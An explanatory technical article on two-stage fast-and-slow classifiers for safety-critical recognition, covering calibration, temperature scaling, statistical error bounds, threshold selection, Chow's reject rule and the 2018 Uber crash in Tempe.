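# Fast and slow classification for safety-critical recognition: how a fast classifier can fail safe

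## The two-stage design and the terms it needs

Fast and slow classification builds a recognition system from two stages. A fast classifier, usually a neural network, labels every input within a short, fixed time. A slow stage re-examines the inputs whose fast label looks doubtful. This stage may be a program that reasons with explicit rules, a larger model or a person. If the class is still uncertain when the system has to act, the system takes a cautious action called the conservative default. The design appeals to engineers who work on cars, clinical tests and content filters because these systems often have to answer quickly and their worst errors are confident ones that nobody notices.

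Suppose a camera on a self-driving car picks up a person walking a bicycle, and the fast classifier returns probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. A system that took the most probable class would wrongly plan for a cyclist. The mistake matters because a cyclist usually rides along a lane, while a person on foot may walk straight across it. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) uses this image to explain its version of the two-stage design. The paper proposes the design and argues for it, but reports no experiment.

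### The bicycle image, step by step

The image first passes through a network that removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and partial obstruction as far as possible, so the classifier receives a standardised picture of the object. The fast classifier then produces its probabilities. Salay and Czarnecki assume that it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the images that get a top probability of 0.55, about 55% should belong to the class ranked highest.

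The next step is a test called "good enough". A distribution passes if one class is near 1 and the rest are near 0. A nearly flat distribution fails, and may indicate an odd-looking specimen, such as a cyclist on an unusual machine. A distribution with two classes close together, such as 0.55 and 0.40, also fails, and may indicate a look-alike. The paper sets no numerical threshold for the test and treats low confidence as one possible trigger among several.

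If the test fails, the system's next step depends on how much time it has. When the person with the bicycle is far ahead and is slowing the traffic, there are seconds to spare, so the system passes the image to the slow stage. This step is called a hand-over (other writers say deferral, delegation or escalation). In this design the slow stage is symbolic reasoning, a program that applies written knowledge about what cyclists and pedestrians are. It forms rival hypotheses and checks them with yes-or-no queries about the image, such as whether anybody is sitting on the bicycle. A fast classifier answers each query, and a doubtful answer can trigger another round of reasoning. The slow answer overrides the fast one, and Salay and Czarnecki require it to be no worse than the fast one. Being slow does not guarantee this, so the slow stage has to be built to meet the requirement.

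If the person appears suddenly in front of the car, the slow stage takes too long to help. The driving software then receives the label with its uncertainty and picks an action that is safe whether the person is a cyclist or a pedestrian, since those two classes have a combined probability of 0.95 here. As a result, the car sometimes slows down unnecessarily.

This design works only if the classifier's probabilities show its doubt. If the classifier had returned a probability of 0.98 for cyclist on the same picture, the image would have passed the test and never reached the slow stage. Salay and Czarnecki concede that a look-alike produces visible doubt only if the list of classes includes a suitable rival to take some of the probability. They also leave open how a classifier that must answer fast can recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data.

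### The borrowed psychology

The two-stage design comes from dual-process theory, the view in psychology that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Salay and Czarnecki call these Type 1 and Type 2. They are roughly the same as System 1 and System 2, the names made popular by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

The engineers borrow default-interventionism, the account in which a fast process always supplies a default answer. Slow thought corrects that answer only when the problem is hard or new enough and the person cares enough to make the effort. People who feel sure of their first answer are less likely to think again. Salay and Czarnecki cite Kahneman and the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich for this account, which clearly resembles the "good enough" test.

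The cautious default resembles human behavior less closely. Salay and Czarnecki find it intuitive that people in a hurry would err on the safe side, taking a half-seen figure for a pedestrian because that calls for more care, but they admit that research hardly supports this. The relevant studies of time pressure concern gambling, where hurried people may take bigger risks than people with time to think, and it is unclear how well a result about losing money applies to braking for a pedestrian. The cautious default therefore has to be justified on engineering grounds.

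Dual-process theory is disputed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide drafted with the help of language models, lists the main objections. Osman argued that the evidence fits a single system whose properties vary by degrees. Keren and Schul pointed out that speed, effort and awareness do not always vary together in experiments, so a process can be both quick and deliberate. Roitman keeps the vocabulary as an analogy for grouping machines by how they compute an answer, which seems appropriate. The safety of a two-stage classifier depends largely on its error rates, which engineers can measure whether or not the mind has two systems.

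### Counting the errors

Confidence is the probability that the fast classifier assigns to its own answer, 0.55 for the bicycle image. The acceptance threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system uses the fast answer instead of handing the input to the slow stage. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, the bicycle image goes to the slow stage. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the fast answer. The accepted-error rate, known in the literature as selective risk, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers the accepted-error rate.

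An undetected error is a wrong answer from either stage that the system acts on as if it were right. A false positive for a class is an input that gets the label without belonging to the class, and a false negative is a member of the class that doesn't get the label. Calling the person with the bicycle a cyclist is both a false positive for "cyclist" and a false negative for "pedestrian". How dangerous an error is depends on the situation. Salay and Czarnecki observe that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may change nothing while the person is still far ahead. A single error rate, including any in the calculations below, therefore counts harmless and deadly mistakes together.

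Wrong answers can slip through among the accepted fast answers or among the slow ones, and the total is

$$\text{total undetected error} = c \times r + (1 - c) \times s,$$

where $c$ is the coverage, $r$ is the accepted-error rate and $s$ is the error rate of the slow stage on the inputs it receives. Suppose that 1,000,000 images arrive. The system accepts the fast answer on 95% of them, and 1 in 10,000 of those answers is wrong. The slow stage gets the other 5% and errs on 2% of what it gets.

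| Route | Inputs | Share wrong | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer accepted | 950,000 | 0.01% | 95 |
| Hand-over to the slow stage | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 1,095 |

The slow stage handles one image in twenty but produces more than nine tenths of the errors. Halving its error rate would remove 500 errors, compared with about 48 from halving the accepted-error rate.

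This does not mean the slow stage performs poorly, because it receives the hardest images. If the fast classifier would have got a third of them wrong, handing them over has cut the errors from nearly 17,000 to 1,000. To find out whether hand-over helps, engineers have to compare both stages on the same doubtful inputs. The slow stage's accuracy on an average sample of images is a poor substitute, because the average image never reaches it.

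The equation also assumes that the slow stage always returns a result in time. When the result is late, the system uses the conservative default. This adds no undetected errors, but it can cause a needless stop, delay a diagnosis or make the filter block a harmless message.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, gives measured values for the fast classifier's part of the sum. It studies classifiers that withhold doubtful answers and leave the surrounding system to handle those inputs. In one experiment, a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, had to detect attacks in records of network traffic. A fifth of the test data belonged to kinds of attack absent from its training data. Alone, the forest was wrong on 12.33% of inputs. After the researchers added a check on the input and a check on the confidence, the classifier withheld 24.45% of its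 answers, and the wrong answers that got through fell to 2.25% of all inputs. Coverage was thus about 75.6% and the accepted-error rate about 3%.

Only 41% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. In a two-stage design, the slow stage would have to handle all of them, and if it got one in ten wrong, it would add 2.4 percentage points of error, more than the accepted answers contribute. But these proportions vary widely with the data. On records of air and oil leaks in a control system, Zoppi and colleagues cut a random forest's errors from 12.57% to 0.12% with a check on the input alone, and over 99% of the answers the check withheld would have been wrong.

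### Stopping, or having to carry on

Withholding an answer helps only if the system has something harmless to do instead. A system fails safe when it can move to a harmless state and stay there. Railway systems can do this. Zoppi and colleagues explain that when a component sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the rest of the system treats it as faulty and stops it. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so aerospace systems have to keep operating while they handle the missing answer.

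Content filters and clinics are mostly closer to the railway, since a filter can hold a message back and a clinic can order a second test. A car is in between. It can brake or pull over, but stopping in a fast lane can be dangerous too, and Salay and Czarnecki concede that there may be no action that is safe for every class still in question.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 closely resembled the bicycle example. A test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and finally to "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software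 dropped the record of her earlier movement, and it treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. An unstable label therefore led the software to predict no movement, which is nearly the opposite of a conservative default. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in rule then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

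The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* confirms that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the agency found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The crash therefore doesn't prove that a better classifier would have saved the victim. It does show that detecting uncertainty helps little unless a rule makes the system act cautiously when it is uncertain. More than five seconds passed between detection and impact, which might have been enough for some kinds of slow stage. A rule to slow down for unidentified objects near the lane would not have needed a slow stage.

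### Relatives in engineering

The ideas behind the design predate the 2022 proposal. Pattern recognition has long had the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold an answer, and detector cascades, which run fast tests first and slower ones only on the inputs that remain. Fault-tolerant software has recovery blocks, in which the system calls an alternative program if a check rejects the main program's output, and another if that output is rejected too. Zoppi and colleagues link recovery blocks to the delegating classifiers that Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2004, a group in which each classifier specialises in the inputs on which it is confident. Control engineering has Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s that pairs a complex main controller with a simple, trusted fallback.

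Czarnecki (2024), in *Dual-Process System*, presents his pattern as a refinement of Simplex and extends the fast-and-slow idea from labelling one object to driving the whole car. The fast part is a chain of neural networks that perceives the scene, predicts what others will do and plans a path. The slow part consists mainly of symbolic rules. It monitors the fast part's intermediate results and final plan rather than waiting for a hand-over, as the slow stage of 2022 does. If the plan breaks a safety rule or confidence in it is too low, the monitor substitutes a fallback such as a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A basic fallback, like stopping by the roadside, is available at once, and the monitor analyses the situation in more detail when time allows. Czarnecki acknowledges that the design makes the system more complex, that the rules have to cover enough of what can go wrong, and that engineers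 have to keep the two parts consistent as both change. He offers no test results either.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses similar terms for a different design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Think Fast and Think Slow" architecture. The fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data. The slow component is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a single decoder that generates the car's path, so the slow model does not take over when the fast component has low confidence. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, and that a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.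 That layer is more like Czarnecki's monitor than the slow model is. These are the company's own accounts, and even if its safety record is as good as it claims, that record is weak evidence for a design in which low confidence triggers a hand-over.

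## Calibrating the fast classifier where it is most confident

With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the slow stage can correct a wrong label that has a confidence of 0.94, but the system accepts one with 0.999 without passing it to the slow stage. Most inputs also score above the threshold. If 1 in 1,000 of the 950,000 accepted answers in the earlier example had been wrong instead of 1 in 10,000, there would have been 950 undetected errors instead of 95.

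Calibration matters most for confidence scores between the acceptance threshold and 1. It is also hardest to measure there, because errors are rare and the usual measures average over the whole range of confidence.

### Calibrating one label or all of them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration through the predicted class $\hat{Y}$, its confidence $\hat{P}$ and the true class $Y$:

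$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

This is calibration of the top label, as in the earlier example of images with a top probability of 0.55. It doesn't depend on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. Top-label calibration is enough for an acceptance threshold, because the threshold is applied only to the top probability.

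Calibration of the whole probability vector is a stricter condition. If $\hat{p}(X)$ is the full list of probabilities for an input $X$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid \hat{p}(X) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every list } q.$$

Under the stricter condition, images that get 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car are cyclists 55% of the time, pedestrians 40% and cars 5%. If 55% of them were cyclists and the other 45% were cars, the top label would still be calibrated, because "cyclist" would be right 55% of the time. But a driving system that prepared for a cyclist or a pedestrian, relying on their combined probability of 0.95, would be prepared for the true class only 55% of the time. Salay and Czarnecki's cautious action depends on their assumption that the whole distribution is calibrated. This is hard to check because two images almost never get the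 same list of probabilities. Testers have to pool similar lists, and the number of pools grows quickly with the number of classes.

Hand-over needs good ranking as well as calibration, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Neither kind of calibration guarantees this. If a classifier is right on 93% of images and gives every image a confidence of 0.93, its top label is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A classifier can also rank well and be poorly calibrated.

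### What the average hides

Nobody can check the definition of calibration directly, because confidence is a continuous number and a finite test contains few inputs at any exact value. The usual remedy is to split the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

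$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of inputs in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total.

Suppose a classifier gives 9,000 of 10,000 inputs a confidence of 99.9%, and 0.4% of those answers are wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.003 and the bin's weight is 0.9, so the bin adds only 0.0027, or 0.27%, to the ECE. If the other 1,000 inputs are perfectly calibrated, that is the whole ECE, and only one of the nineteen results that Guo and colleagues report for their recommended repair method is lower. But the system has accepted 36 errors, when a confidence of 99.9% implies 9.

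Binning can hide even this small gap. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, so the top one runs from about 93.3% to 100%. Suppose the classifier gives 900 of the remaining inputs a confidence of 95% and gets 98% of them right. It makes 18 errors on these inputs, 27 fewer than the expected 45. This cancels the 27 extra errors on the inputs at 99.9%, so the top bin shows no gap.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It does not help in this example, because the step from 99.9% to 99.6% quadruples the errors but changes accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and a sparsely filled bin in the middle of the range will often show a larger gap by chance. Reliability diagrams plot accuracy against confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) includes them because they show the whole confidence range,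 which a single number cannot. But on an axis from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.003 is about as thick as the plotted line.

For a two-stage system, a count of errors is more informative. Adding up one minus the confidence for every accepted answer gives the number of errors that the classifier's confidence implies, which engineers can compare with the number they find. In the example, the confidence implies 9 errors and the engineers would find 36.

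### Temperature scaling and its limits

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, against 4.85% for a much smaller network of an older design. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this happens because a large network can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident once it labels nearly all its training images correctly.

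Their recommended repair, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the conversion:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit labelled data kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With $T = 2$, the bicycle image's 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 become about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

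In tests, the method cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and another network's ECE on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible repairs often did worse. One that fits a matrix of numbers to the logits raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49%, because it had too many parameters for the available data.

Temperature scaling cannot make a two-class classifier better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With two classes, the confidence is

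$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d/T)},$$

where $d$ is the larger logit minus the smaller. A larger $d$ gives a higher confidence whatever $T$ is, so the inputs keep their order. With $T = 2$, accepting everything above 0.81 after scaling selects the same inputs as accepting everything above 0.95 before it. If the engineers keep the threshold at 0.95 after scaling, coverage falls and the accepted-error rate will probably fall too, but they could have had the same result by raising the old threshold to about 0.997.

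With three or more classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence can change. An input with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 ranks above one with 0.58, 0.42 and almost 0, but with $T = 2$ their confidences become about 0.46 and 0.54. The new ranking may be better or worse, because it comes from the same logits and the method chooses $T$ to improve the probabilities rather than the ranking.

A classifier can also be underconfident. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies a small language classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent, such as asking for the weather or setting an alarm. When the classifier is confident, the assistant answers from a store of earlier responses. Otherwise, it passes the request to a large language model. On MASSIVE, a public set of requests, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, but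 its confidence was mostly between 0.15 and 0.65. Its ECE was 0.515, almost entirely because of underconfidence, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.040. On a harder set, NyayaBench v2, the ECE fell from 0.423 to 0.077. The model has only 22 million parameters and learned from eight examples per class, so these figures are weak evidence about large models. They do show that a given threshold doesn't mean the same thing for every classifier, since before temperature scaling, a threshold of 0.95 would have sent practically every request to the slow stage.

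Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, measured how much such repairs help a system that hands inputs from one model to another. Their gate predicts whether a simple decision tree will do nearly as well on an input as a large random forest. Recalibration reduced the gate's ECE from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of inputs that the system could safely give to the decision tree changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Uddin and colleagues conclude that this share depends mainly on how well the gate ranks inputs, as the two-class argument would suggest.

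### How many tests a low error rate takes

Even a well-calibrated confidence score is only an estimate. To claim that at most one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong, engineers have to count errors on inputs whose true class they know.

Suppose they test $n$ accepted answers and find no errors. If the true accepted-error rate were $r$ and the tests were independent, the chance of this would be $(1 - r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

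$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, showing an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accepted inputs without an error, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At a coverage of 75%, the engineers need 40,000 labelled inputs to get 30,000 accepted ones. The test also cannot verify a rate of 1 in 10,000 if the labellers make a mistake once in 1,000 images.

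The 95% is a property of the method. If the true error rate is above the target, a test like this passes at most 5% of the time. Higher assurance requires more data, and Uddin and colleagues use 90%, at which 300 tests without an error give a bound of 0.76%, or about $2.3/n$ for $n$ tests.

When errors do occur, the exact binomial bound replaces the rule of three. It is also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, after two statisticians who published it in 1934. With $e$ errors in $n$ accepted tests, the bound is the rate $b$ that solves

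$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of being wrong, 0.05 for a 95% bound. The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer if the true rate is $b$. With $e = 0$ it reduces to $(1-b)^n$, the formula above. For rare errors the solutions are close to these:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Accepted tests needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
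|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 170,000 |

A test that permits no errors needs fewer cases but is hard to pass. A classifier that errs once in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 test cases without an error, which is what the 95% bound is meant to ensure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to err only about once in 285,000 cases. With 170,000 test cases and ten permitted errors, a classifier that errs once in 24,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing. The engineers have to fix the size of the test beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they extend the test after every error until the bound looks good enough.

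Looser formulas need far more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound for averages, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. After 30,000 tests without an error, it gives an upper bound of about 0.7%, seventy times the exact bound. Lowering the Hoeffding bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million tests without an error.

### Choosing the threshold without spoiling the bound

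These bounds apply to a threshold that the engineers fixed before they saw the test data. In practice they want to use the data to help choose the threshold, since a lower one means fewer hand-overs. Suppose they try 100 thresholds, compute a 95% bound for each, and keep the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. This procedure tends to select thresholds that may be too lenient and look acceptable only because this sample happens to contain few errors.

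*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance that at least one of $N$ overly lenient thresholds passes its test as $1 - (1 - \delta)^N$, assuming the tests are independent. For 100 thresholds and a $\delta$ of 0.05, this is over 99%. Real thresholds share most of their accepted inputs, so their tests tend to pass or fail together. This makes the chance lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

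Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, handle this by limiting the number of thresholds they try and dividing $\delta$ among them. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, takes a trained classifier, a target for the accepted-error rate and $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold.
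3. Count the accepted examples and their errors, and compute the exact binomial bound with $\delta / k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After $k$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

The chance that any of the $k$ bounds is wrong is at most $k \cdot \delta/k = \delta$. With 5,000 examples there are only 13 rounds, so the correction is mild. The last threshold may have failed, so the user has to compare the returned bound with the target.

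Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on photographs, with $\delta$ set to 0.001. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they used about 5,000 labelled images and a classifier with 93.5% accuracy. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of new test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, with a target of 2%, a stronger network accepted only 25.9% of images, or 59.4% when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.

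These targets are far from 1 in 10,000, and the sample is too small to guarantee a rate that low. With 5,000 images, 13 rounds and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the procedure could not return a bound below about 0.19%, even if the classifier made no errors.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids dividing $\delta$ by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that its accepted-error rate exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were exactly the target. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most $\delta$. The procedure stops at the first failure, and any threshold that has passed is safe to use.

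Suppose the target error rate is 1% and $\delta$ is 5%. At a threshold of 0.999, the classifier accepts 1,000 examples and gets 3 wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, there would be 3 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time. This is below $\delta$, so the threshold passes. At 0.998, the classifier accepts 1,200 examples and gets 7 wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, there would be 7 or fewer errors about 9% of the time, so this threshold fails. The procedure stops, and the engineers use 0.999.

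The stopping rule makes a correction unnecessary. A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate is above the target. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

The order of the thresholds must not depend on the test results. If the starting threshold is very strict, it may accept so few examples that it fails the test even without an error, which ends the procedure at once. In their ImageNet experiment, with a target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues skip every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 of the 5,000 examples. For a target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% assurance, the starting threshold would have to accept at least 30,000 examples.

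Uddin and colleagues cite the same principle for their gate, but their algorithm starts with the most lenient threshold and tries successive thresholds until one passes. Each additional test is another opportunity for a threshold to pass by chance, so their claim that the search needs no correction is doubtful. Their experiments found few violations, but this cannot replace the missing step in their argument.

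### A separate certificate for noisy chips

A simpler solution is to choose the threshold on one set of data and verify it on another. *RACE-AIMC* (Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, 2026) does this for analog chips that carry out a neural network's arithmetic inside the memory. These chips save energy, but noise and faulty cells distort the results differently on each chip. The system runs one chip, accepts its confident answers and sends the rest to an exact digital version of the network.

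Yousuf and Lueker-Boden simulated six chips and divided 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images into three groups. They used 3,000 to correct each chip's systematic bias, and 2,000 to set the thresholds and choose a chip. They froze these choices and used the last 5,000 images once, to compute an exact binomial bound. Since they tested only one threshold on those images, the bound needed no correction for multiple testing.

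The researchers targeted an accepted-error rate of 10%, but set the thresholds to meet a stricter 8% to allow for chance variation in the final test. All five simulated runs passed. On average, the chip answered 70.9% of the images, 7.1% of those answers were wrong, and the 95% upper bound on that error rate was 7.8%. When the researchers set the thresholds to meet 10% instead, coverage rose by about six percentage points, but only three of the five runs passed. A failed certificate is safe as long as the engineers do not adjust the threshold and retest on the same images. If they do, those images become tuning data, and the engineers need new ones for the test.

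The confidence score in this experiment was the gap between the two largest logits. This gap isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense, but the bound still holds because it is based on error counts and uses the score only to rank inputs. Four other scores, including the ordinary top probability, gave almost the same coverage, between 70.5% and 71.7%.

A poor classifier can also get a certificate, but with lower coverage. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden removed the three best chips from the pool, average certified coverage fell to 6.5%, and one of the five runs failed. The experiment used no physical chips, so it supports the statistical procedure more than the hardware.

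### Comparing the bounds on small data sets

Basu used the assistant requests to compare nine methods of computing a guarantee. The MASSIVE set had 1,102 requests in 8 classes and NyayaBench v2 had 280 in 20 classes. Basu used about half of each set to choose the threshold and the rest to test it. The table gives the coverage that four of the methods achieved on the test half, with a $\delta$ of 0.10. The percentages at the top are the error targets.

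| Method | MASSIVE, 1% | MASSIVE, 5% | MASSIVE, 10% | NyayaBench, 5% | NyayaBench, 10% | NyayaBench, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, δ divided among 100 thresholds | none | none | 73.8% | none | none | 14.4% |
| Hoeffding with Learn-then-Test | none | 51.5% | 94.0% | none | 3.4% | 26.0% |
| Exact binomial with Learn-then-Test | 48.5% | 83.9% | 100% | 5.5% | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Betting with Learn-then-Test | 6.0% | 83.9% | 96.0% | 5.5% | 18.5% | 41.1% |

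In the betting method, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible error rate as the results come in, and a rate is ruled out if betting against it would have made the gambler rich. Basu calls it the tightest method that uses no outside data, but on MASSIVE the exact binomial bound did much better at 1% and slightly better at 10%. Basu also adds data from a related task to give the gambler a head start. On NyayaBench this raised coverage at the 5% target from 5.5% to 6.9%, about two more requests in a test set of 146, and it made no difference at the higher targets.

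Basu's targets in this table limit the share of all requests that the system accepts and gets wrong, which is $c \times r$ in the sum for total undetected error. Dividing a target by coverage gives the corresponding limit on the accepted-error rate. For the exact binomial bound on MASSIVE with a 1% target, that limit is about 2.1%. On NyayaBench with a 10% target, where coverage is 18.5%, the guarantee would allow 54% of accepted answers to be wrong. The classifier did much better in a test run with the same coverage, where 2.1% of all requests were accepted errors, which is about one accepted answer in nine.

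None of the nine methods exceeded its target on the test half of either set. All nine used the same single split of each set, so their successes are not independent and are weaker support than they may appear.

An average over all classes can also hide a high error rate in one class. Basu tried to compute a separate guarantee for each of the eight classes on MASSIVE, with a target of 10%, but only one class had enough data. Basu estimates that each class needs about 120 labelled examples at that target. For a car, the error rate on pedestrians matters more than the average over all road users. To show that accepted answers are wrong for at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, engineers would need about 30,000 accepted test cases showing pedestrians, with no errors.

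### Tests that resemble the road

Every bound described here assumes that the test inputs and the inputs met in use come from the same distribution. Most of the derivations also assume the inputs are independent. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden assume the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, which means that the order of the inputs carries no information. Temperature scaling also depends on its tuning data and later inputs coming from the same distribution, and calibration can deteriorate badly when the inputs change.

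Driving data easily breaks the independence assumption. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they show mostly the same streets, weather and road users. If the classifier handles one pedestrian correctly in a hundred consecutive frames, that is much closer to one successful test than to a hundred. Engineers who apply the rule of three to frames will therefore claim far more certainty than they have. They should instead count separate encounters, drawn from the full range of places and conditions in which the car will operate.

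Engineers can build some allowance for change into the bound. One of Basu's methods guarantees the target even if the error rate in use is up to one percentage point higher than in the test data. On MASSIVE, with a target of 10%, this allowance reduced coverage from 73.8% to 62.7%. The engineers still have to guess how large the change will be, and the method only suits lenient targets, because an allowance of one percentage point is a hundred times a target of 1 in 10,000.

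## Deciding which cases to hand to the slow stage

So far the acceptance threshold has been a number that engineers test against an error target. An older approach derives it from costs.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 1, a hand-over costs $d$, and the fast classifier's confidence $p$ is the true probability that its answer is right. Then

$$\text{expected cost of accepting} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{cost of a hand-over} = d,$$

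so accepting is at least as cheap as handing over when

$$1 - p \le d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge 1 - d.$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error is as bad as 20 hand-overs, $d$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. Accepting the bicycle image at a confidence of 0.55 would then have an expected loss of 0.45, nine times the loss from a hand-over. If an error is as bad as 10,000 hand-overs, the threshold rises to 0.9999.

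Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 lets the system accept another 2% of all inputs. The answers on those inputs are wrong about 5.5% of the time, so the errors grow by 0.11% of all inputs. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at every threshold without any labelled examples, but only if the confidence is exactly right.

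*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they always do in practice. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier is overconfident about cyclists but not about cars, for example, a stricter threshold for "cyclist" removes errors without sending more cars to the slow stage. Like Basu's separate guarantees for each class, this requires more test data.

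The cost $d$ can also be hard to set, because few people can say how many needless hand-overs are as bad as one missed pedestrian. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes an alternative that does not need $d$. Engineers fix the error rate they can tolerate on accepted cases and look for the classifier with the largest coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure and Learn-then-Test both work this way.

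### Cascades in which only one answer is final early

Chow's rule treats every label alike, whereas a detector cascade lets its early stages give a final answer for only one label. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the best-known example, a face detector built to run at 15 frames per second on an ordinary computer of the time.

The detector moves a window over the image, at many positions and sizes, and passes the contents through a series of classifiers. If any classifier returns "no face", the detector permanently rejects that window and moves on. If the classifier returns "face", the window goes to the next classifier, which is usually slower and more discriminating. The detector counts a window as a face only if it passes every stage.

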